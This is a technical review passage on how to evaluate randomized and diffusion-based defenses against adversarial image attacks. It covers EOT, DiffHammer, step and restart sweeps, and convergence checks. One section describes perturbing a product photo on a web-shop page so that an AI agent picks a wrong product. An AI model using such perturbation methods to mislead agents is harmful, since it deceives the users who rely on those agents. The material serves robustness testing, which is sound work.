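An attack that gets 42% of its signs wrong can still work, because it takes many steps and changes many color values at once. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had this error rate and their errors were independent, about 1,780 of them would move in the right direction in a typical step, and nearly every step would raise the expected loss. Real errors are not independent, since a single noise draw affects the whole image, so some steps will move large parts of the image in the wrong direction.

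Over many steps, the errors also partly cancel. In 100 steps with one draw each, a color value moves the right way about 58 times and the wrong way 42 times, for a net gain of 16 steps. But the perturbation bound limits this gain. With ε at 8 levels and a step of 2 levels, a value can move only four steps from its original color before the projection stops it, and a short run of bad draws can bring it back. If the true gradient stays the same, the value will spend about 76% of a long attack on the correct side of its original color. Cutting the step size to 1 level raises that to 93%, because crossing back then takes more wrong steps. Keeping the 2-level step and using 20 draws per step raises it above 99%.

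An attack that samples the defense's randomness once per step can work, particularly if its steps are small and the defense isn't very noisy. According to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), most defenses that randomly transform the input are not random enough to withstand even standard PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes breaking a random defense without EOT, but recommends averaging the gradient over n queries instead of averaging the results of n failed attacks, because an iterative attack needs a stable gradient. Repeating an attack whose gradient is too noisy mostly produces more failures.

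### When the draws disagree

Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that, for diffusion purifiers, even an accurately estimated average gradient may be the wrong direction. They argue that different purifications of one image can have different weaknesses, so a change that fools the classifier on some draws can make a correct classification more likely on others. The gradients then conflict, and following their average may not work against any of the purifications. The paper calls this the "gradient dilemma".

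A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the attacker can choose a single number r between −8 and 8. On 60% of draws, group A, the loss is highest at r = 6 and the classifier errs when r is above 5. On the other 40%, group B, the loss is highest at r = −6 and the classifier errs when r is below −5. If each loss falls off with the square of the distance from its peak, the average loss is highest at

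r = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−6) = 1.2

The classifier is right on every draw at 1.2, but an attacker who ignored group B and moved to 6 would fool it 60% of the time. Using more attack replicates (a larger H_adv) doesn't help, because it reduces sampling noise without removing the conflict between draws, so the attack only settles more exactly on 1.2.

Wang, Fu and colleagues prove a general version. If the best perturbations for two groups are far enough apart, relative to the height and sharpness of the two peaks, then attacking the average is less effective than attacking one group alone. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that each group's loss curves downward everywhere, like an upside-down bowl. If each draw's margin instead changes linearly with r, as 5 − r in group A and 5 + r in group B, the cross-entropy loss curves upward and its average has no peak in the middle. An attack that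 starts at 0 then moves toward the larger group and ends at r = 8, where it fools all of group A. Neural networks fit neither case exactly, so the theorem shows that the trap can exist but not how often it occurs.

They suggest it might be common because some categories have several distinct forms. To make a cat look like a dog, it may be easier to imitate one breed than all breeds at once, and different purifications may pull the image toward different breeds. They built a small simulation with a class made of two separate clusters. Purification drew a point toward one cluster or the other depending on the noise, and points along the diagonal between the clusters received conflicting gradients.

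The evidence from real images is less direct. Depending on the purifier, between 32.6% and 46.3% of test images fooled the classifier on some but not all of ten purifications, which Wang, Fu and colleagues interpret as a sign of unshared weaknesses. But an image that fooled the classifier half the time through noise alone, with no conflicting groups, would give the same mixed results. They also report that gradients in the two groups they identified pointed in clearly different directions, but some difference was to be expected because their method had sorted the draws partly by those gradients.

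### DiffHammer's selective attack

Their remedy, also called DiffHammer, tries to find the largest group of draws that a single perturbation could fool and then follows only that group's gradients. It adapts expectation maximization, a statistical method that alternates between guessing which group each item belongs to and improving the solution under that guess. One step works like this:

1. Purify the current image ten times. For each cleaned copy, record the loss and its gradient at the cleaned copy, which is the gradient that identity BPDA would use.
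2. Look for one further change that would fool as many of the ten draws as possible. To avoid running any network again, estimate each new loss as the current loss plus the change multiplied by the gradient.
3. Give each draw a weight between 0 and 1 according to its estimated loss after that change. Draws that the common change would fool get weights near 1.
4. Average the ten gradients using these weights.
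5. Choose the draw whose own best change would do most to fool the others, and differentiate through that purification only. This "gradient grafting" replaces ten expensive backward passes with one.
6. Blend the result with the gradient from earlier steps, and hand it to an ordinary attack such as PGD. The new gradient's share at step t is 1/√t, so it counts for half at step 4 and a fifth at step 25.

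In the one-dimensional example, steps 2 and 3 would give group A weights near 1 and group B weights near 0, so the attack would move toward 6 instead of 1.2. If every draw had the same weakness, all the weights would be near 1 and the method would behave much like ordinary EOT.

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, against three purifiers. One was DiffPure. GDMP purifies the image four times in a row while steering it to stay similar to the input. The third, LM, adjusts the image until a diffusion model considers it more probable. These figures are average accuracies over ten purifications of each image:

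| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 49.41% | 17.99% |
| DMI, an attack designed to transfer between models | 45.64% | 43.40% | 38.81% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 41.64% | 16.15% |

DiffHammer was also fast, reaching 90% of the best attack's performance in 13 to 20 steps. On larger photographs at ε = 4/255, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 38.36%, compared with 54.30% for PGD with EOT. The advantage mostly disappeared when the classifier behind the purifier was adversarially trained. Wang, Fu and colleagues attribute this to weaker conflicts between gradients.

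These results don't isolate the effect of selecting draws because, unlike the PGD baseline, DiffHammer also blends gradients across steps, which reduces sampling noise, and uses a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. The ablation study varies the type of gradient, the blending and the number of draws, but never sets all the weights equal while keeping everything else the same. DMI does not select draws, yet it closed most of the gap between PGD and DiffHammer on DiffPure and GDMP. It did much worse on LM, where PGD was already close to DiffHammer.

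### A later test with corrected gradients

Kassis and colleagues inspected DiffHammer's code and concluded that it computed gradients through the purifier incorrectly. They reimplemented the selective attack with their own gradient code and compared it with a standard attack that weights all draws equally, using 256 CIFAR-10 images, ten draws and ε = 8/255. They scored each attack twice, first counting an image as robust only if the classifier is right on all ten purifications, then counting it as robust if the majority vote is right.

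| Purifier and attack | Right on all ten | Right by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, equal weights | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, selective | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, equal weights | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP, selective | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under majority vote, the selective attack beats the standard attack by three images out of 256 on DiffPure and does considerably worse on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues conclude that selecting draws doesn't help and can hurt. Correcting the gradients mattered more. Under the selective attack with corrected gradients, DiffPure classified 10.16% of images correctly on all ten runs, compared with 22.66% under the same attack in DiffHammer's original evaluation, although the two evaluations used different samples of images.

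They also object to the theory, arguing that an attack with accurate gradients changes how the purifier processes the image, so draws do not fall into fixed vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. That is a fair criticism of treating the groups as permanent, but it doesn't rule out conflicts at a particular point in the search. In the one-dimensional example, the losses already include r's effect on the purifier, and their average still peaks at 1.2.

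One figure in their table favors DiffHammer: on DiffPure, the selective attack left 18 fewer of the 256 images (7 percentage points) correctly classified on all ten runs. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to chance, but 18 images is rather a lot for chance alone. Selection should also help under this rule, because the attack needs to fool only one draw in ten, whereas a majority vote requires fooling more than half. GDMP shows no such advantage, so the evidence for selection comes from a single purifier. Averaging all draws equally remains the better-supported default, at least against a defense that pools its draws before answering.

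## More steps and restarts, and checking that the attack has converged

Once an attack has a usable gradient, the evaluator has to choose the number of steps, their size and the number of restarts. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with many steps because they think few realistic attackers could compute 100 but not 1,000. They also mention one case where white-box gradient descent needed a million steps.

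### What later steps do

With a step size of 2/255 and ε = 8/255, PGD can move a color value from its original level to the edge of the bound in four steps, and from one edge to the other in eight. If the loss were linear in the input, the attack would finish within eight steps, because every value would have reached the edge with the higher loss.

A real network's loss is curved, so the gradient changes as the image moves, and some of the 3,072 values end up at the wrong edge of their allowed range. Later steps move those values back across, which changes the gradient again. Extra steps therefore refine the perturbation's direction without making it larger, and some networks need far more refinement than others.

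The best-known example is adversarial logit pairing, which Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) as an addition to adversarial training. The method trains the network to produce similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. They claimed state-of-the-art accuracy under attack on ImageNet, reporting 27.9% at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack was targeted, so it had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

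*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) started from the defense's own evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

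Their plots of the loss around test images suggest why 20 steps had not been enough. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. Attacks on the defended network took more steps to converge than attacks on an undefended one. But both networks ended up with roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255, so the defense had only made adversarial examples slower to find.

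The 0.6% is not strictly a correction of the 27.9%. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that the defense's creators had released, and the creators told them that the published figures came from different, unreleased models.

### Step size when the gradient is noisy

A randomized defense slows the attack further. In the earlier example, where one draw per step gives the right sign 58% of the time, each update moves a color value in the right direction by only 0.16 of the step size on average. With 2-level steps, it takes about 25 steps to reach the edge of an 8-level bound, compared with four if every sign were right.

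Smaller steps are slower but steadier. At half a level per step, the value takes about 100 steps to move the same distance, but it is then on the correct side of its original color more than 99% of the time, compared with 76% for 2-level steps.

An attack can combine the advantages of large and small steps by starting with large steps and shrinking them later. But once the steps are tiny, the image can barely move, so the loss levels off even if the attack hasn't found a good point. An evaluator who doubles the step count should therefore stretch the whole schedule, because adding 100 tiny steps to the end of a finished attack tests very little.

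An attack should return the best image it finds during a run. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last image instead, even if it failed and an earlier one had fooled the model. They re-examined a defense with a deliberately jagged loss surface, and the attack in its original evaluation had discarded a successful image this way for 23% of the test images. For a defense without randomness, keeping the best image also guarantees that extending a run can't raise the measured accuracy. For a random defense, the "best" image may have succeeded only because of a lucky draw, so the evaluator has to test it again with fresh randomness.

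### Restarts

PGD follows the gradient from its starting point, so it can end at a local maximum of the loss even when a higher one exists within the perturbation bound. A restart runs the attack again from a new random point. If a fraction p of starting points leads to an adversarial example, then r independent starts find one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. When p is 1 in 1,000, ten starts succeed about 1% of the time, 1,000 starts 63% of the time, and 10,000 starts almost always.

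Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied adversarial logit pairing and two related methods that need less computation because they don't use adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two different clean images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. They tried many combinations of step size and step count, then added restarts, and counted an image as robust only if the model still classified it correctly after the attack from every start. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with ε set to 76.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

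| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The step size and the step count both changed between the first two attacks, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The third attack added only restarts, which lowered logit squeezing's accuracy by 34 points. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for some digits and found that the attack succeeded only from a good starting point.

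Restarts also reversed the ranking of the two adversarially trained networks. With one start, the network with logit pairing appeared about a point more accurate under attack, but after 10,000 starts it was 2.3 points less accurate. That difference is only 23 digits out of 1,000, but an evaluator who stopped at one start would have picked the network with logit pairing.

Adversarial logit pairing helped in at least one test, though much less than its creators had claimed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the best version kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best adversarially trained network without it. Mosbach and colleagues tested one of the creators' released models, which was fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% when they increased the number of steps from 10 to 400 and doubled the step size, and to 3.6% with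 100 starts.

Ten thousand starts of 200 steps require two million gradients per image. That is feasible for a small digit classifier but not for a purifier that runs a diffusion model at every step. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier studies. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* puts the usual gain from repeating PGD at a few percentage points, which fits the adversarially trained networks in the table but not the logit-squeezed one. The gain depends on how bumpy the loss surface is, which an evaluator can't know before trying restarts.

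### A procedure for choosing the step count

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. Together with the lessons about step size and restarts, this gives a workable procedure:

1. Fix the test images, ε, the method of computing gradients and the number of attack replicates. Choose a first step count N large enough for a color value to cross the whole bound several times, allowing for noise.
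2. Run the attack with N steps, then 2N, then 4N, stretching any step-size schedule each time. Stop when a doubling changes robust accuracy by less than the sampling error.
3. At that N, try half and double the step size.
4. Add random starts until they too change accuracy by less than the sampling error.
5. If step 3 or step 4 lowered accuracy noticeably, go back to step 2 with the better settings.

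An accuracy of a, measured on n test images, has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). At 50% accuracy, that is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images, 2.2 for 512 and 11 for 20. A test on few images can therefore pass step 2 just because it is too imprecise to detect a change.

Comparing the two runs image by image is more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 512 images, 20 are misclassified only in the longer run and 6 only in the shorter one. Accuracy drops by 14 images, or 2.7 points, and the standard error of that change is roughly √(20 + 6)/512, or 1.0 point. The drop is probably real, although it is barely larger than the standard error of either run's accuracy.

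The loss reveals an unfinished attack earlier than accuracy does, because it also changes for images that the model still classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues use it to check convergence automatically. For each image, they divide the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and count the attack as unfinished if the result is 1% or more. One defense, an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, was originally evaluated by its designers with a 10-step attack, and the check flagged every test image in that evaluation. When Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

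Some evaluators also run one much longer attack, as Hill and colleagues did with a 1,000-step test of their energy-based defense.

### Two sweeps from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) proposed oscillatory predictive learning in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The network consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators start in random states, so the defense is random even though it does not purify its inputs. The sweep used CIFAR-10, with five restarts and five attack replicates throughout. Accuracy without an attack was 86.81%.

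| Bound | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.80% | 77.90% | 76.51% | 76.10% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 82.32% | 82.28% | 82.26% | 82.11% |

In the ℓ∞ row, the first doubling lowers the score by 1.90 points and the last by 0.41. If the sweep covered all 10,000 test images, the standard error of each score is about 0.43 points, slightly more than the last drop, so the procedure would stop at 100 steps. If the drops kept shrinking at the same rate, further doublings would lower the score by less than half a point in total.

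But that forecast holds only for an attack that averages 5 draws per step. *DRIFT* reports that robust accuracy at 8/255 fell by about 19 points on a different random defense when the attack averaged 20 draws per step instead of 5.

The other sweep comes from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested purifiers for AI agents. An agent was given a picture of a web shop with five products and asked to choose one. The attacker tried to make it pick a particular wrong product by changing that product's photo by up to 64/255. A diffusion model cleaned the page before the agent saw it. One version, DC-4, added more noise to the parts of the page that the agent's vision model responded to most strongly, while the other, G@0.2, used the same noise level everywhere.

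The main attack ran for 60 steps and halved its step size after step 40. To check convergence on 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps, delayed the next halving until step 120, and added one restart of 100 steps with a PGD variant that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Purifier | After 60 steps | After 180 steps and a restart | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 97.5% | 95.0% | −2.5 points (−7.5 to 0.0) |
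| G@0.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | −15.0 points (−30.0 to −2.5) |

For G@0.2, the 60-step attack had clearly not converged. The DC-4 result is compatible with convergence but also with a loss of several more points, because each of the 20 pages is worth 5 points. The extra steps and the restart were added together, so the table doesn't show which of them made the difference. Both starting figures are far above the main results on 60 pages (57.5% for DC-4 and 50.8% for G@0.2), for which Lin and colleagues took the worst of three perturbations for each page. The check probably followed only one of the three, so the 15-point drop can't simply be subtracted from the main result.

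The same attack settings were nearly adequate for one purifier but clearly inadequate for a similar one. Evaluators therefore need to run the sweep on each defense rather than reuse a step count from another.

### Telling robustness from a stalled attack

A curve that levels off shows that this attack has stopped finding new adversarial examples. It may have found nearly all of them, or it may be stuck.

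In the ℓ2 row of the oscillator sweep, ten times as many steps lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points. But when Habibi and colleagues made adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and fed them to the defended network, accuracy fell to 78.52%, 3.6 points lower than under the 100-step attack with access to the whole defense. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the transferred images lowered accuracy to 70.59%, a gap of 5.5 points.

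That is a familiar warning sign of gradient masking. The white-box attack was missing adversarial examples, and the curve was flat because of the attack's limits. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce accuracy further. Their headline figure is still 76.63%, from a standard package of attacks, although the transfer result already gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

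Other tests look for the same problem from different directions.

An attack should succeed once the perturbation bound ε is very large. Half the color range is enough, because the attack can then turn any image solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Pintor and colleagues removed the bound for six published defenses, most of them from a widely used benchmark, and the attack still failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each model. They conclude that those evaluations are unreliable. That may be too strong, since a search can get stuck far outside the original bound without having missed an adversarial example inside it. The result is a reason to try another attack, but it doesn't measure how far the reported accuracy would fall.

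The accuracy to expect at a large ε also depends on the threat model. When Lin and colleagues raised ε to 128/255 on ten shop pages, accuracy fell to 30% for DC-4 and 35% for G@0.2. The gray-image argument doesn't apply here, because the attacker could alter only a wrong product's photo, not the right one's.

To check that an attack works, the evaluator can switch off the defense's randomness by drawing one set of random numbers, using it for every run and attacking the resulting fixed model. According to Carlini and colleagues, if the attack fails even then, it is probably not working correctly. If it succeeds, they suggest restoring the randomness gradually and checking that success declines. Success against the fixed model shows that the optimizer works, so any later failure has to do with the randomness, but it doesn't show that the random defense is weak. *Protecting Neural Networks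 with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), whose defense switches at random between several paths through a network, includes attacks computed on one fixed path as well as attacks with EOT.

Black-box attacks that use only the model's outputs should do worse than a white-box attack on nearly every image, not just on average. One such gradient-free method, Square Attack, left the oscillator network with 81.81% accuracy. Habibi and colleagues take this as the expected order, with the black-box attack weaker than the white-box one. That is weak reassurance, because Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks too. The same noise may have weakened both attacks. The transfer attack avoids this problem because it searches for adversarial images on a model without randomness.

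Athalye and colleagues suggest a random search of 100,000 or more points inside the bound, to look for adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. This test produces false alarms on a randomized defense. If the model misclassifies a harmless image once in 1,000 runs, it will make about 100 errors in 100,000 tries even if the perturbations have no effect, so the evaluator has to rerun every hit with fresh randomness.

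Passing several of these tests is stronger evidence of robustness than a flat curve alone. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports stable accuracy for a randomized defense under 1,000 steps and 10 restarts. Square Attack and transfer attacks were weaker than the white-box attack, and EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, which suggests that noise was not weakening the attack. But Pintor and colleagues compare such checks to software testing, because they catch known faults but passing all of them doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

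### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and uses many layers of the network to classify the result. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and then takes the third-highest value for each class, so that errors in a few layers can't determine the prediction.

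The defense looked promising because it kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks with preset settings. It also seemed to pass the test with a very large bound, since an unbounded attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced cat-like features.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother but left a substantial dip where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed it, though small spikes remained.

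They then planted adversarial examples by replacing the network's final layer with one trained so that every input has a differently classified input close by. Any adequate attack should find these known examples, but the attack from the defense's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. A flat curve leaves open whether the attack missed adversarial examples or there were none to find. On the modified network, where they are known to exist, a failed search means that the attack missed them.

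Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. They trained the defense with its official code and measured accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images, averaging ten runs.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| Final attack, after a correction | 11.3% |

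Running PGD for 500 steps beat AutoAttack by 8 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large number of steps helping with the noise. They gained another 21 points by generating the adversarial images on a simplified copy of the defense, without CrossMax, and then testing them on the real one. When they attacked the real defense directly, the loss converged poorly. More steps alone would therefore probably have left accuracy at a plateau well above 11%, which an evaluator might have mistaken for robustness.

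The correction concerns a bug in the attack behind the 3.5% that the first version of the paper reported for CIFAR-10. The attack's last stages took images that had nearly succeeded, refined them on the real defense, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that each round enforced the 8/255 bound correctly, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of from the original image.

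A color value that began at 100 could therefore reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third, and 20 rounds allowed a change of up to 160 levels. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 30.5 after four. One image from the attack had changed by 83 levels, more than ten times the bound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. The corrected figure of 11.3% is still far below 62%, so the defense's claim is false even after the correction.

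The bug enlarged ε with each round of the attack. Accuracy kept falling as the attack ran for more rounds, as it would in a successful sweep, where more computation uncovers real weaknesses.

Fort, who helped create the defense and so has an interest in the outcome, ran his own attack within the correct bound. He used a larger version of the model than the one Zhang and colleagues had attacked, and its preliminary accuracy under attack was over 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. He also showed two of the successful adversarial images to a lecture audience, with a short list of labels. Most people chose the same wrong label as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Fort argues that some successful attacks at 8/255 may change what a picture shows. Two selected images are weak evidence for that, and they don't account for a drop of 50 points.

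Anyone running a long sweep can guard against this kind of bug by using code independent of the attack to measure how far each finished image is from the original. The corrected version of the paper includes a separate script for this.

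## More random samples per step, and how to divide a budget

Besides adding steps, an attacker can increase the budget against a randomized defense by averaging over more random draws at each step. Each extra draw requires running the whole defense again.

### What an attack costs

The cost of attacking one image is roughly

cost = N × H_adv × R × C

Here N is the number of steps, H_adv the number of attack replicates, R the number of restarts, and C the compute needed for one pass through the defense. With identity BPDA, C is mostly the purifier's forward pass. A full-gradient attack also backpropagates through the purifier, so its C is much larger.

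With the settings that Hill and colleagues used on the energy-based defense, and with C counted in Langevin updates, this comes to

50 × 15 × 5 × 1,500 = 5,625,000 updates per image

That figure is a maximum and excludes verification. Each check of an apparent success uses 150 new purifications, which add 225,000 updates, the same number as ten attack steps. Averaging 150 copies at every step would require ten times as much computation per run, which is why Hill and colleagues used 15 copies to screen for apparent successes.

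The formula counts steps and replicates equally, but replicates can run in parallel if the graphics processor has room for them, while each step has to wait for the one before it. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* calculates the difference in its appendix for a batch of B images. The attack needs N × H_adv rounds of computation if the processor can hold only B images at a time, but only N rounds if it can hold H_adv × B.

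Attacks on purifiers often run out of memory first. The same appendix describes a trial attack on DiffPure that took several hours for eight CIFAR-10 images on an 11 GB card. That fits the timings from Nie and colleagues, who measured 10.56 seconds for one purification of a CIFAR-10 image on a larger card. An attack with 100 steps and 20 replicates needs 2,000 purifications, which would take nearly six hours if run one at a time, not counting the gradients.

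### The scaling test on the energy-based defense

Hill and colleagues checked whether 50 steps and 15 replicates had been enough, using a fixed set of 1,000 randomly chosen test images.

Hill and colleagues first extended the attack to 1,000 steps with 20 replicates. A single run of that length takes up to 30 million Langevin updates per image, more than five times as many as the main attack with all its restarts. Most of the images that broke did so within the first 50 steps, and a small number broke over the next few hundred. They suspected that some of the late breaks came from leftover randomness in the 150-copy check rather than from the attack.

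They then varied the number of replicates. The attack grew stronger up to 20 or 30 replicates and then leveled off, though their appendix puts the leveling-off at about 15 to 20. The 15 replicates they had used therefore gave a slightly weaker attack than the strongest of this kind, and they expected the five restarts to make up for part of the difference. They had used only 7 replicates in a side experiment comparing different numbers of Langevin updates, and noted that this made the defense look slightly better than it was.

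Hill and colleagues concluded that their reported robustness accurately approximated how the defense performs against BPDA+EOT, and that more computation would make it only slightly more accurate. The test reasonably supports that conclusion as worded. The long run used 20 replicates, so gradient noise probably wasn't hiding the benefit of the extra steps. But every run used identity BPDA, and averaging more replicates removes noise from that approximate gradient without improving the approximation. The later attack with exact gradients did far more damage to a retrained version of the defense.

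### The saturation point moves

Two other sweeps suggest that it would be a mistake to apply this test's figure of "20 to 30 replicates" elsewhere.

Nie and colleagues varied the number of replicates in their attacks on DiffPure, using CIFAR-10 and three threat models. Under the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, robust accuracy stopped falling at 5 replicates. Against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colors, it kept falling until 20. Under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the number of replicates seemed to make no difference. The purifier was the same kind each time, so the saturation point depends on what the attacker may change as well as on the defense. Nie and colleagues used 20, the largest number needed under any of the threat models, as their default for all three.

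*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* still lists DiffPure's attack budget as a red flag. It argues that 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws may be inadequate, since published attacks on simpler defenses used far more. The paper's own results weaken that comparison, because it broke two of those defenses with only 200 and 500 gradients per image. DiffPure's sweep also flattens at the end, which is some evidence that sampling noise was no longer limiting the attack, though it can't show that the gradients were otherwise correct.

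The second sweep comes from *DRIFT*, a defense that passes each image through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random. Training pushes the filters' gradients apart, so that an attacker who averages them gets a weak signal. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet for one of the networks DRIFT protects.

| Perturbation bound | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
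| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 5.82 points |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 13.76 points |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 19.05 points |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 19.04 points |

At 1/255, the second doubling lowered accuracy by only about a point, so the attack was close to leveling off. At 8/255, it lowered accuracy by another 6.34 points, half as much as the first doubling. If each further doubling had half the effect of the one before, accuracy would end up near 12%.

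*DRIFT* puts this sweep in an appendix. Its main comparison lists the same network's accuracy at 4/255 as 64.17% under a BPDA+EOT attack with 5 draws and 56.74% under EOT without BPDA. The 20-draw attack lowered accuracy to 38.57%, a much tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy. Computation can't have been the obstacle to using more draws in the main comparison, because the defense takes 0.4 milliseconds per image. *DRIFT* also averaged 128 draws at every point of a plot meant to show that the loss surface is smooth.

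Random sampling may also have been unnecessary here. If the choice of filter is the defense's only randomness and all four are equally likely, an attacker can get the exact average gradient in four passes by running each filter once. Five random draws take one more pass and include all four filters only 23% of the time, compared with 78% for ten draws and 99% for twenty. Part of the decline in the table may therefore come from filters that the smaller samples missed. The obvious next test would be an attack that runs each filter in turn, which *DRIFT* doesn't report.

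### Many steps or many draws

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 1,000 gradients per image. They could take 1,000 steps with one draw each, 100 steps with 10 draws each, or 10 steps with 100 draws each.

Optimization theory offers a first answer. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for noisy gradient methods, in which the remaining error after N steps shrinks in proportion to 1/N + σ/√N, where σ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Averaging H_adv draws divides σ by √H_adv, which gives

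error ∝ 1/N + σ/√(N × H_adv)

N × H_adv is the total number of gradients. With a fixed total, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides the gradients between steps and samples per step, and the first term shrinks as the number of steps grows. If σ is 10 and the total is 1,000, the first term is 0.001 for 1,000 steps, 0.01 for 100 steps and 0.1 for 10 steps, while the second term is 0.32 in each case. The division therefore matters little unless there are very few steps.

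The result assumes a well-behaved loss with a single peak and a well-chosen step size. It also applies to steps along the gradient itself, whereas PGD uses only the gradient's signs. A small calculation suggests that sign steps can behave similarly. It uses the color value from the earlier example, whose gradient has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and ignores the perturbation bound. The table shows the results with ten gradients.

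| How the attacker uses ten gradients | Average progress | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 2 levels, averaging ten draws | 0.95 levels | 1.8 levels |
| Ten steps of 0.6 levels, one draw each | 0.95 levels | 1.9 levels |
| Ten steps of 2 levels, one draw each | 3.2 levels | 6.2 levels |

The first two rows are almost equivalent. An attack without averaging can do about as well as one with it, but it needs a step size smaller by a factor of about √10. If the evaluator removes averaging without reducing the step size, as in the last row, the value swings across most of the allowed range.

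### Random defenses that fall without averaging

In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that EOT helps only when a defense is sufficiently random. The experiments are in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, which measures an attack's strength by its total number of gradients. An attack with k steps and m draws per step (PGD-k with EOT-m) has strength k × m. A real white-box attacker isn't limited to a fixed number of gradients, but comparing attacks of equal strength separates the benefit of EOT from the benefit of extra computation.

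The first test case rotated each photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradients per image and ε = 8/255, the attack fooled the classifier every time, whether it took 10 steps with 5 draws each or 50 steps with one draw each. When the attack targeted a particular wrong label, both versions succeeded 99.0% of the time.

They then took published attacks that had broken five defenses with heavy averaging, and ran them again with one draw per step.

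| Defense | Published attack, steps × draws | Success | Without averaging, steps × draws | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
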